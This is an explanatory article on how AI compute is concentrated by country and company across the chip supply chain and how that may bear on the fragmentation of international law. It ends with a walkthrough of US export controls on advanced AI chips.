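# Geopolitical concentration of AI compute and the fragmentation of international law

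## What are AI compute and legal fragmentation?

AI compute is the specialised processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It consists mainly of advanced chips in large data centres. Most of it is in a few countries and belongs to a few firms, chiefly in the United States and, far behind it, China. Legal fragmentation is the division of international law into separate rules and institutions that overlap, conflict or bind different groups of states. International law has always been somewhat fragmented because no world legislature exists to keep treaties consistent with one another. The two subjects are connected because many governments now want rules for AI, but only a handful have much control over the hardware. Whether that imbalance explains why the rules are fragmented is an open question.

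### From chip design to a user abroad

Suppose a shopkeeper in Nairobi asks ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the US company OpenAI, to translate a supplier's contract. The translation depends on work done in several other countries.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed to render graphics and later found well suited to the arithmetic of AI. It also supplies the software for programming them, but it has no factory to make them. TSMC in Taiwan does the fabrication, printing the circuits onto silicon wafers with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw finer patterns than older light sources. Memory chips, many of them South Korean, go into the same package as the GPU. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues,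 2024) identifies design, EUV lithography and fabrication as steps that a small number of actors dominate. These steps are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny others access.

One chip is of little use for a large model. A data centre supplies the electricity, cooling and fast networking that let thousands of chips work as a single machine. Its owner is often a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and is often not the company whose name is on the product. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. So one company can control a model while another controls the hardware it runs on, and the data centre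 may be in a country where neither is based.

OpenAI trains its model in the data centre. The model is a neural network, the technology behind most current AI, and consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, software repeatedly feeds text through the network, measures the error in its predictions of what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The three technical inputs to training are compute, data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and the finished model are easy to copy and share, whereas compute relies on chips, which are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. Training produces a file of parameters, which developers usually refine further, for instance with feedback from people.

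Running the finished model is called inference. The shopkeeper's request travels over the internet to a data centre, where chips apply the stored parameters to it and produce a reply piece by piece. Many copies of the model run at once for many users. No part of this chain has to be in Kenya. Kenyan law can apply to the sale of the service to Kenyans, but the factory, the servers and the weights may all be under other countries' jurisdiction. A Kenyan company could reduce this dependence somewhat by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines, but it would still have to get those machines.

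### How to count compute

Engineers count the work of training in operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. (The technical name is "floating point operations", after the way computers store numbers with fractions.) The total for a training run follows from four quantities:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak that the chips achieve × seconds of running time

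An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If 10,000 of these chips run at 40 per cent of that peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

Inference has no such fixed total, because the compute it uses grows with every question users ask. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, with a higher share going to research and development in 2024. Most of that 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The number of operations used to train one released model is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its developer needed.

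Capacity is the more useful quantity for comparing companies or countries. It is the number of operations per second that all their chips could perform. Chips differ a good deal in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit operations because leading developers now commonly use them in both training and inference.

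US export law uses another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The two measures usually rank chips in the same order, because halving the length of the numbers tends to double how many operations a chip can perform per second. The H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 1,000 trillion 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about 16,000 in either case.

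Both measures rely on chips' stated specifications. Slow memory, weak networking or poor software can keep a chip far below its stated peak, which a count of H100-equivalents does not capture. The number of chips is also an estimate, because manufacturers do not consistently disclose their sales. Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence intervals span about a factor of two, so the estimates can distinguish very large totals from small ones but are poorly suited to ranking similar ones.

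Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then the company's compute drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes. With one million H100-equivalents, a developer could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

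### Three things that people call fragmentation

Lawyers, political scientists and business writers all say that AI governance is fragmented, and they often mean different things by it.

International lawyers usually use "fragmentation" to mean conflict between rules. The standard example is the MOX Plant, a nuclear facility at Sellafield in the United Kingdom. Its possible environmental effects were the subject of three separate procedures, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a regional convention on the north-east Atlantic, and European Community law. All three sets of rules appeared to cover the same facts. Koskenniemi (2006) used the case in *Fragmentation of International Law* to ask which set should decide the matter, and found no ready answer. The law-of-the-sea judges had held that even identical rights in different treaties exist separately, and that different institutions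 might apply the same words differently.

Political scientists more often use "fragmentation" to mean overlapping institutions. They call a set of institutions that govern the same broad issue with no hierarchy among them a regime complex, a term Raustiala and Victor introduced in 2004. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on one of the newer bodies in the field, recounts a 2025 mapping of more than a hundred AI institutions. The mapping found that they were concentrated in Europe and only weakly divided by function, so many do similar work. Such overlap need not create contradictory obligations, and it may even help, since competing forums can experiment. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), which discusses the scholar Matthijs Maas's use of the same concept, also mentions a different problem, gaps in the law. For example, maritime law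 long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which makes it unclear how the law applies to autonomous ones. Calling such a gap fragmentation is confusing, because the problem is a shortage of rules.

In business and policy writing, "fragmentation" tends to mean that domestic laws differ. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* uses "regulatory fragmentation" this way and tells companies to adapt to it. A clearer name is regulatory divergence, the growing difference between states' domestic laws on the same subject. If one country requires labels on AI-generated images and its neighbour does not, a company operating in both has two sets of rules to follow, but neither state has broken international law and no treaties conflict.

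National AI laws can diverge without international law fragmenting, and international law can fragment without national laws diverging. Two states with very different AI statutes might ratify the same treaty, and two with nearly identical statutes might join rival organisations. Evidence that the European Union and the United States regulate chatbots differently is therefore weak evidence about international law, although writers on AI often conflate the two. Koskenniemi did see a resemblance between the division of international law into specialist regimes and its older division into national legal systems. But the two problems have different remedies, and the best-known legal remedies address only conflicting rules.

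### The 2006 study and its tools

Those remedies come from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that works to codify and develop international law. In 2000 it put "Risks ensuing from fragmentation of international law" on its long-term programme. Two years later it set up a study group and gave the topic a milder title, which referred to "difficulties arising from the diversification and expansion" of the law. The work ended in 2006 with a long analytical study by the group's chairman, Martti Koskenniemi, and a set of 42 conclusions, *Fragmentation of International Law*.

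In the study group's account, states build trade law, environmental law and human rights law to solve particular problems, each field develops its own principles and expertise, and sooner or later the fields collide. The group thought these collisions reflected real differences in what states want, and so treated them as something to manage. It deliberately left aside which court or organisation should have authority over which, because it thought institutions settle this best among themselves. The study therefore has little to offer on overlapping institutions, the terms in which political scientists usually describe AI governance.

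For conflicting rules, the lawyer's first step is to look for a reading under which both can stand. Only if that fails does one rule have to give way, and the International Law Commission set out several techniques for the two steps:

- **Special law over general law** (*lex specialis*). When two rules deal with the same subject, the more specific one normally has priority, because it fits the circumstances better. The general rule survives in the background and fills gaps. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the human right to life continues in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary.
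- **Later law over earlier law** (*lex posterior*). When all the parties to a later treaty were also parties to an earlier one on the same subject, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty about treaties, contains this rule. It works best between treaties that belong to the same regime.
- **Article 103 of the UN Charter.** Obligations under the Charter prevail over obligations under any other international agreement. This covers binding decisions of the Security Council as well as the Charter's own articles. The losing rule stays valid but does not apply to the extent of the conflict.
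- **Reading treaties in the light of other law.** Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention tells anyone interpreting a treaty to consider whatever other international law bears on the question and binds the parties in their dealings with each other. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice refused to read a clause of a 1955 treaty between Iran and the United States in isolation from general international law.

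The conclusions are not binding, and they did not lead to a treaty. The United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2012) records that the Commission took note of them, as did the UN General Assembly in December 2006. Their authority comes from the binding law they restate, mainly the Vienna Convention and the Charter.

### Two clubs of states

All these techniques work on rules that bind the same states. Suppose instead that the rules bind different states. States A and B make AI chips and sign an agreement that lets members sell chips only to data centres that admit foreign inspectors. States C and D buy chips and sign a separate agreement that requires members to keep foreign inspectors out. A company in A now wants to sell chips to a data centre in C.

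Giving priority to the more specific rule or the later treaty does not help, because no state is subject to both rules. A is not bound by the buyers' agreement, nor C by the sellers'. Article 103 would settle the matter if the Security Council adopted a binding decision on inspections, but China and the United States can each veto one. Article 31(3)(c) brings in only rules that apply between the parties to a treaty, which excludes the other club's agreement. The two clubs do share customary law and the Charter, and a judge might consult the buyers' agreement as evidence of what the word "inspector" commonly means, but that would not get an inspector admitted. The sale therefore never happens, even though both states meet all their obligations.

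If a fifth state, E, joins both clubs, the agreements conflict in the strictest sense, because E can obey one only by breaking the other. Under Article 30(4) of the Vienna Convention, E owes each club what it promised that club. The International Law Commission concluded that no general rule determines which treaty E should carry out and which breach it should answer for. It recommended negotiation and clauses, drafted in advance, that specify which treaty takes priority, but both depend on the clubs wanting to agree.

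Koskenniemi defines a conflict as two rules that "suggest different ways of dealing with a problem", which is broad enough to include the stand-off between A and C, but the tools cover fewer cases than the definition. He seems to have been aware of this, since he quoted the lawyer Wilfred Jenks, who had observed in 1953 that treaties were developing within separate groups of states, rather like separate national legal systems. Interpretation can do a lot within such a group, but between groups it mostly depends on politics. The reasons states join one group or another therefore matter more for AI than the details of treaty conflict.

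### The hypothesis and its rival

The concentration of AI compute is one possible reason international law is fragmenting. The hypothesis is that states without chips or data centres must rely on those that have them, and respond in different ways. Some align themselves with a supplier, some try to build their own capacity, and some play suppliers off against each other, while the suppliers look for ways to keep their advantage. Each strategy needs its own laws and agreements, and these diverge. Powerful states may also split the law on purpose, but the hypothesis does not depend on this.

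*Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) makes a closely related argument but starts from the power of private companies. In its account, a handful of them control the critical inputs to AI, beyond the reach of domestic regulators and international bodies. States respond outside multilateral institutions, with export controls on advanced chips, infrastructure partnerships and bans on foreign platforms. The result is what Weymouth calls techno-blocs, coalitions of states and firms that share control of key AI inputs and exclude others. If the underlying problem is firms' power over governments, even a state with many data centres has reason to worry, and a simple ranking of countries by compute would miss this.

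The argument that concentrated compute fragments the law could fail at any step. Concentration creates little dependence if older chips and open-weight models are good enough for most purposes. Dependence might lead states to the same strategy of adopting the supplier's rules to stay in its favour. Rules can also diverge for reasons unrelated to chips, such as different traditions of privacy or free speech. If the argument is right, states in similar positions on compute should make similar legal choices even where their politics differ. Compute could be concentrated and the law fragmented by coincidence, so observing both isn't enough to show that one causes the other.

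The rival view is that the same concentration makes common rules easier, because only a few parties have to agree and their hardware is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues gave this view its technical basis, arguing that compute suits regulation because large clusters can be detected, suppliers can deny users chips, capacity can be measured, and few actors control production. Others have since built treaty proposals on this work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one by Haydn Belfield that includes an international AI agency and a chip agreement, each modeled on a nuclear-age precedent, and objects that such plans rely on monitoring technology that is not yet ready.

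The two views are closer than they look. Sastry and colleagues listed "decoupling" among the risks of governing through compute, meaning that countries under pressure have an incentive to build separate supply chains to escape it. The hypothesis describes the same incentive, since a supplier that uses its chokepoint to enforce common rules gives others a reason to escape those rules. Whether the rules hold or others escape them probably depends on how quickly those others can build their own chips.

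## How concentrated is AI compute?

Concentration varies a lot along the supply chain. One company makes every EUV lithography machine, while many companies own data centres full of AI chips. A country can also be strong at one stage and absent from the next. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and separates the positions that a country's companies hold from the positions on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one position is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its own firms and four on its territory, including outsourced assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov point out that neither hosting the activity nor being home to the company is enough by itself to give a government control.

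### Equipment, fabrication, memory and design

Lithography is the most concentrated step in the AI compute supply chain: ASML has 100 per cent of the market for EUV machines. Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that sells supply-chain data, estimates that Taiwan had about 90 per cent of leading-edge AI chip fabrication in 2025, all of it at TSMC. South Korea had about 6 per cent, the United States 3 and China 1.

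Each AI processor sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips piled on top of one another so that data reaches the processor fast enough. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 88 per cent of the HBM market, according to Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026). Closelooknet is an anonymous website, so the figure is only a rough guide. HBM is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Its share of component costs rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

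Nvidia's share of the chip design market depends on how that market is defined. WireScreen gives it about 92 per cent of discrete GPUs (those sold as separate chips). The Taipei Times (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives it 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, followed by Google and Amazon, with a small share for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Both figures can be right, because Google and Amazon design AI chips that are not GPUs. The difference hardly matters when comparing states, since all three leading designers are American. Huawei is the only non-American company among the five designers in Epoch AI's sales data.

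### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a useful proxy for how far China can supply itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The strongest, the Ascend 950, performs 8-bit arithmetic at about half the rate of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output for the year is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is about 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 per cent.

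Memory is the main constraint. Chinese manufacturers make too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and US export controls limit what Huawei can buy abroad. Epoch AI got its figure of 1.5 million chips by adding up Huawei's possible sources of memory. It estimates that about 750,000 chips use slower memory that China makes in large quantities, 430,000 use Samsung HBM from a stockpile topped up by smuggling, 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 use other smuggled HBM. Roughly a third of the chips contain foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out this year.

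Fabrication also limits Huawei. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made a separate estimate using deliberately generous production figures for Huawei: 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, and 2 million in 2026. Even so, it put Huawei's computing power at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. Epoch AI now thinks that Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025, but Huawei's share is still around 4 per cent.

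These comparisons are based on the chips' specifications. Nvidia's software is more mature, so the gap in practice is probably wider. It may be narrower for the parts of inference that depend less on arithmetic than on how fast a chip can read its memory. If the version of the Ascend 950 with the fastest memory costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it matches Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. China's share of world compute is higher than 4 per cent because Chinese companies have bought a lot of Nvidia chips.

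### Location, owner and user

A country's share of the AI compute in data centres can be measured by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. If a US cloud company installs 10,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, the chips are Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user. A table of national shares will use only one of these measures.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the best-known estimate by location, estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI combined customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. According to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which gives the researchers a common starting point for tracing them. The same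 report puts China's share at about 18 per cent when measured by number of chips instead of computing power. Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips, partly because of export controls.

Customs data can mislead about where chips are used. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, so it should import around 15 per cent of world production. Official records show chip imports of only $40 billion, or 3 per cent of the world total. Many of the missing chips presumably arrive inside finished products, so counting only goods labelled as chips would miss them. UN trade data also treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong can be counted as an export twice. Finally, customs records show where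 a server arrived, which may not be where it runs today.

An older study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), provides a rough check. It found about 75 per cent of computing performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, using a dataset of individual machines that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Both methods give about the same American share. The Chinese share is less certain, partly because smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of world compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

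Epoch AI estimates that five US hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), most of it in chips of its own design. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest US hyperscalers. Epoch AI divided its estimates of total chip sales among owners using company accounts, capital spending, outside analysts' estimates and its own studies of large data centres. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

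The 72 per cent in the United States and the 71 per cent that hyperscalers own measure different things. Hyperscalers own data centres in many other countries, and other companies, such as the cloud provider CoreWeave, own some of the chips in the United States. The location estimate also runs into 2026, while the ownership estimate stops at the end of 2025.

Shares of compute by user are the hardest to estimate, because Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks only ownership and most frontier developers rent compute. Colossus 1, for example, is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's table of the largest sites lists its owner as SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and its user as Anthropic, a competitor.

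Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the uncertainty is about how much compute was working. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI's 1.7 million made up 11 per cent of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share was 14 per cent. No comparable estimate exists for whole countries. Making one would require knowing who rents how much compute from whom.

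### Frontier developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) probably had more compute for frontier AI than anyone else at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these five American companies together used less than half of the world's AI compute. Google rents about half of its AI compute to customers or uses it to serve them, and Google and Meta need large numbers of chips for recommendation systems, such as the one that picks what appears in an Instagram feed. The remaining AI compute goes to smaller developers, to people running open-weight models, and to systems for images, biology and robotics.

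Training is more concentrated by country. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models. The total covers only those models, and Poleg had to divide multinational projects among several countries. Governments and universities have only a small part in this work, since industry produces more than 90 per cent of leading models, according to AI Index figures reported by the Taipei Times.

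China does better in models than in chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek as not too far behind the leaders in quality, although Chinese companies owned only about 5 per cent of the world's compute. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Compute is therefore a poor measure of the quality of a country's best model, but probably a better measure of how many people its companies can serve.

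### Built sites and planned sites

Newspapers often rank countries by announced data centres, which mixes chips running today with buildings that may never exist. A ranking could use any of three figures for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028, and according to one unconfirmed report, the campus will grow to as many as 50 buildings.

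Planned totals also favour countries where companies publicise their plans. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart existing and planned AI clusters separately. They treated the Chinese figures for existing clusters as a lower bound because little about China's computing infrastructure is public. They left China out of the chart of planned clusters, which runs to 2030, so adding the two charts together would make it look as if China had stopped building. The planned total for 2030 also includes smaller projects with no completion date.

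Money and land do not guarantee chips either. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that chip production had begun to limit how fast companies can build AI data centres (CNAS, 2026). New chip factories take years to build, so some announced sites will probably open late or partly empty.

Counts of existing data centres have a similar problem because they ignore differences in computing capacity. The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to the AI Index figures in the Taipei Times. But such a count gives Horinger the same weight as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, although Horinger has only 7 per cent of its computing capacity.

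### Cloud regions and compute sovereignty

National shares of compute give little information about the many countries that have almost none. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), the University of Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu took a census of cloud regions, the locations where a cloud company groups its data centres and sells their capacity to customers. Of the 225 regions they found, 132 had AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI), and these were in only 33 countries. Around 160 UN member states therefore had no AI-capable region in the census.

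Hawkins and colleagues judge compute sovereignty, the degree to which a state controls the AI compute it relies on, at three levels:

- **Location.** Are there AI data centres on the state's territory?
- **Owner.** Do domestic companies own those data centres, or do foreign ones?
- **Chip supplier.** Do the accelerators inside come from a domestic company?

A French company that runs Nvidia chips in a data centre near Paris gives France the first two levels (location and ownership) but not the third (chip design). If Microsoft owned the same data centre, France would have only the first. Very few states can have all three, because American and Chinese companies design almost all accelerators. If fabrication were a fourth level, even the United States would lack it, because it depends on Taiwan to make the chips that American companies design.

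*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, sorts countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has the powerful accelerators used to train advanced models. The "Compute South" has older or weaker ones, which are better suited to running models than to training them. The "Compute Desert" has neither. The names deliberately recall the global North and South, but the groups depend on hardware, so a rich country can be in the Desert.

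A census of cloud regions shows which countries have none, but it doesn't measure how large each region is, so one with a few hundred accelerators counts the same as one with tens of thousands. It also covers only capacity that cloud companies offer to the public, which leaves out sites that developers build for themselves and machines owned by governments or universities. So a country in the Desert may have some AI chips, but its companies and ministries will mostly have to rent compute from abroad.

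### A concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, also called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each share, in percentage points, and add the results. Squaring gives large shares more weight. The index is 100² = 10,000 if one party has everything, and close to zero if thousands of parties have tiny shares. The 2023 US merger guidelines treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

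Using Epoch AI's shares by location, the United States contributes 72² = 5,184 to the index and China contributes 10² = 100, for a total of 5,284. The other 18 per cent adds almost nothing if it is scattered over many countries. If it were all in one country, it would add 18² = 324 and bring the index to about 5,610, but that country would then be ahead of China. If no third country has more than China's 10 per cent, the remainder adds at most 10² + 8² = 164, so the index is between about 5,280 and 5,450.

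The same arithmetic works for other stages:

| Shares of | Shares used (per cent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, by company (WireScreen) | ASML 100 | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge AI chip fabrication, by country (WireScreen) | Taiwan 90, South Korea 6, United States 3, China 1 | about 8,150 |
| AI compute since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | United States 72, China 10, others 18 | about 5,280 to 5,610 |
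| AI compute at end of 2025, by owning company (Epoch AI) | Google 25, four other hyperscalers 46 together | at least about 1,150 |

AI compute looks much less concentrated when measured by which company owns it than by which country it is in. Five large companies compete with one another, which matters to a competition authority, but all five are American. A customer unhappy with Amazon can switch to Google, but switching doesn't reduce a government's dependence on the United States.

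The index has some odd properties for a study of power between states. It is not very sensitive to China's share, the number people argue about most. If China had 15 per cent of world compute instead of 10, its contribution to the index would rise by only 125 points, whereas lowering the American share from 72 per cent to 65 would reduce the American contribution by almost 960. The index also does not depend on which countries hold the shares. It would be the same if Switzerland had the 72 per cent, although the politics would be very different. Each stage is treated separately, so the figure for location does not show that the American chips came from Taiwan. Nor does the index measure how easily a buyer can switch suppliers or make do with older chips, which determines whether concentration turns into dependence.

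### Which way concentration is moving

AI compute is becoming more concentrated, both by location and by owner. The United States acquired 78 per cent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何, compared with 72 per cent since 2022. The five hyperscalers' share of ownership rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* reports, from Epoch AI's estimates, that Chinese companies' holdings rose almost fivefold over the same two years, from about 244,000 H100-equivalents to 1.16 million. Their share of the world total still fell. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new capacity grows about 2.5 times a year, so a country that only doubles its purchases each year gets a shrinking share of it.

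Frontier developers may also come to use a much larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of working compute at the end of 2025. In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, if they start at 20 per cent and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Growth on that scale would need enormous revenues.

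Chip design is the exception because it is becoming less concentrated, at least among companies. Shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, about a third of Nvidia's average quarterly output for the year. This weakens Nvidia's position but doesn't change that of the United States, since both companies are American.

China may well become more self-sufficient in chips while its share of world compute shrinks. Foreign chips met 90 per cent of its needs in 2021 and less than 60 per cent in 2025, and the figure could fall to 25 per cent over the next five years, according to Morgan Stanley estimates that Chip Briefing quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. With smuggled memory equal to ten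 times China's domestic supply that year, it would still reach only about 11 per cent. If dependence drives states' legal choices, China's growing self-sufficiency matters more than its shrinking share of compute.

US chipmakers also depend on China. According to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials they buy originates in China, which has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Losing even 5 per cent of supplies can stop a factory if no one else makes the missing part.

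The United States and China both depend on Taiwan for semiconductors. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of the two economies. The estimate covers all semiconductors, and China's large electronics industry probably explains part of the difference. A broader estimate in the Insurance Journal (2026), which includes the collapse of trade and shipping as well as the loss of chips, is that a US–China war over Taiwan would reduce China's GDP by 11 per cent and America's by 6.6 per cent in the first year. The United States is more vulnerable in AI than these ratios suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* notes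 that the American lead itself depends on Taiwan's suppliers, and with only about 3 per cent of leading-edge fabrication at home, the United States could not replace them quickly.

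## How do states control other countries' access to AI chips?

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the best-known account of how networks give states power. Global networks of finance, data and production tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where most others are already connected. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

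Farrell and Newman argue that even a government with the hub on its territory has this power only if its domestic institutions can give orders to the hub. For chips, those institutions must be able to forbid sales (including sales between two foreign companies), make companies disclose who their customers are, and impose penalties that foreign companies will take seriously. The United States gets most of these powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the detailed rules. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can also cut a foreign company off from American technology.

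Other states also control key points in the chip supply chain. ASML exports its lithography machines from the Netherlands under Dutch licences. After American lobbying, the Dutch government has not let ASML ship any extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China.

Chips fit the theory less well than bank messaging does. Export controls mostly affect future purchases, because a chip keeps working after delivery, whatever its maker's government later decides. SWIFT, by contrast, can disconnect a bank at any moment. Rented compute is closer to SWIFT, since the owner of a data centre can end a customer's access the same day.

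### A chip from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose TSMC fabricates an Nvidia B200 in Taiwan, another Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and a Malaysian company wants to install the server in Johor. US law can apply to the chip even though it never enters the United States. Working out whether the sale needs a licence takes several steps.

The seller first classifies the chip. BIS gives each type of controlled product a code, and the code for the most powerful AI chips is 3A090.a. It covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as some weaker chips with high performance for their area. The H100, with a TPP of about 15,830, and the B200, with about 36,000, are both well above the threshold. According to a later amendment (BIS, 2026), foundries and packaging companies have had to presume since January 2025 that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a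 unless they can show otherwise by one of a few approved routes.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology or equipment. An advanced chip meets the rule's test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the factory that makes it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is the product of such technology. Nvidia's B200 meets the test in more than one way, because Nvidia designs its chips in California and TSMC uses American machines throughout its factories. A separate version of the rule depends on the buyer. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries need a licence to send chips to certain Chinese companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties.

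US export controls can also apply to a foreign-made product because it contains controlled American components. Under the de minimis rule, the product is normally exempt if those components make up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations. A Malaysian machine worth $1 million with $200,000 of such components would be under the usual limit. AI servers are rarely exempt, because the chips account for so much of the price and the direct product rule usually covers them anyway.

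Once US law applies, the seller has to check the destination, the customer and the use. Chips going to some countries need a licence whoever the buyer is. Some customers are also restricted wherever they operate. Since November 2023, for example, chips sold to a company headquartered in China have needed a licence even if they are going to its subsidiary in Ireland. The same is true for companies headquartered in Macau and in the other countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed states. End-use controls also require a licence when the seller knows the chips are meant for certain purposes. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious warning signs.

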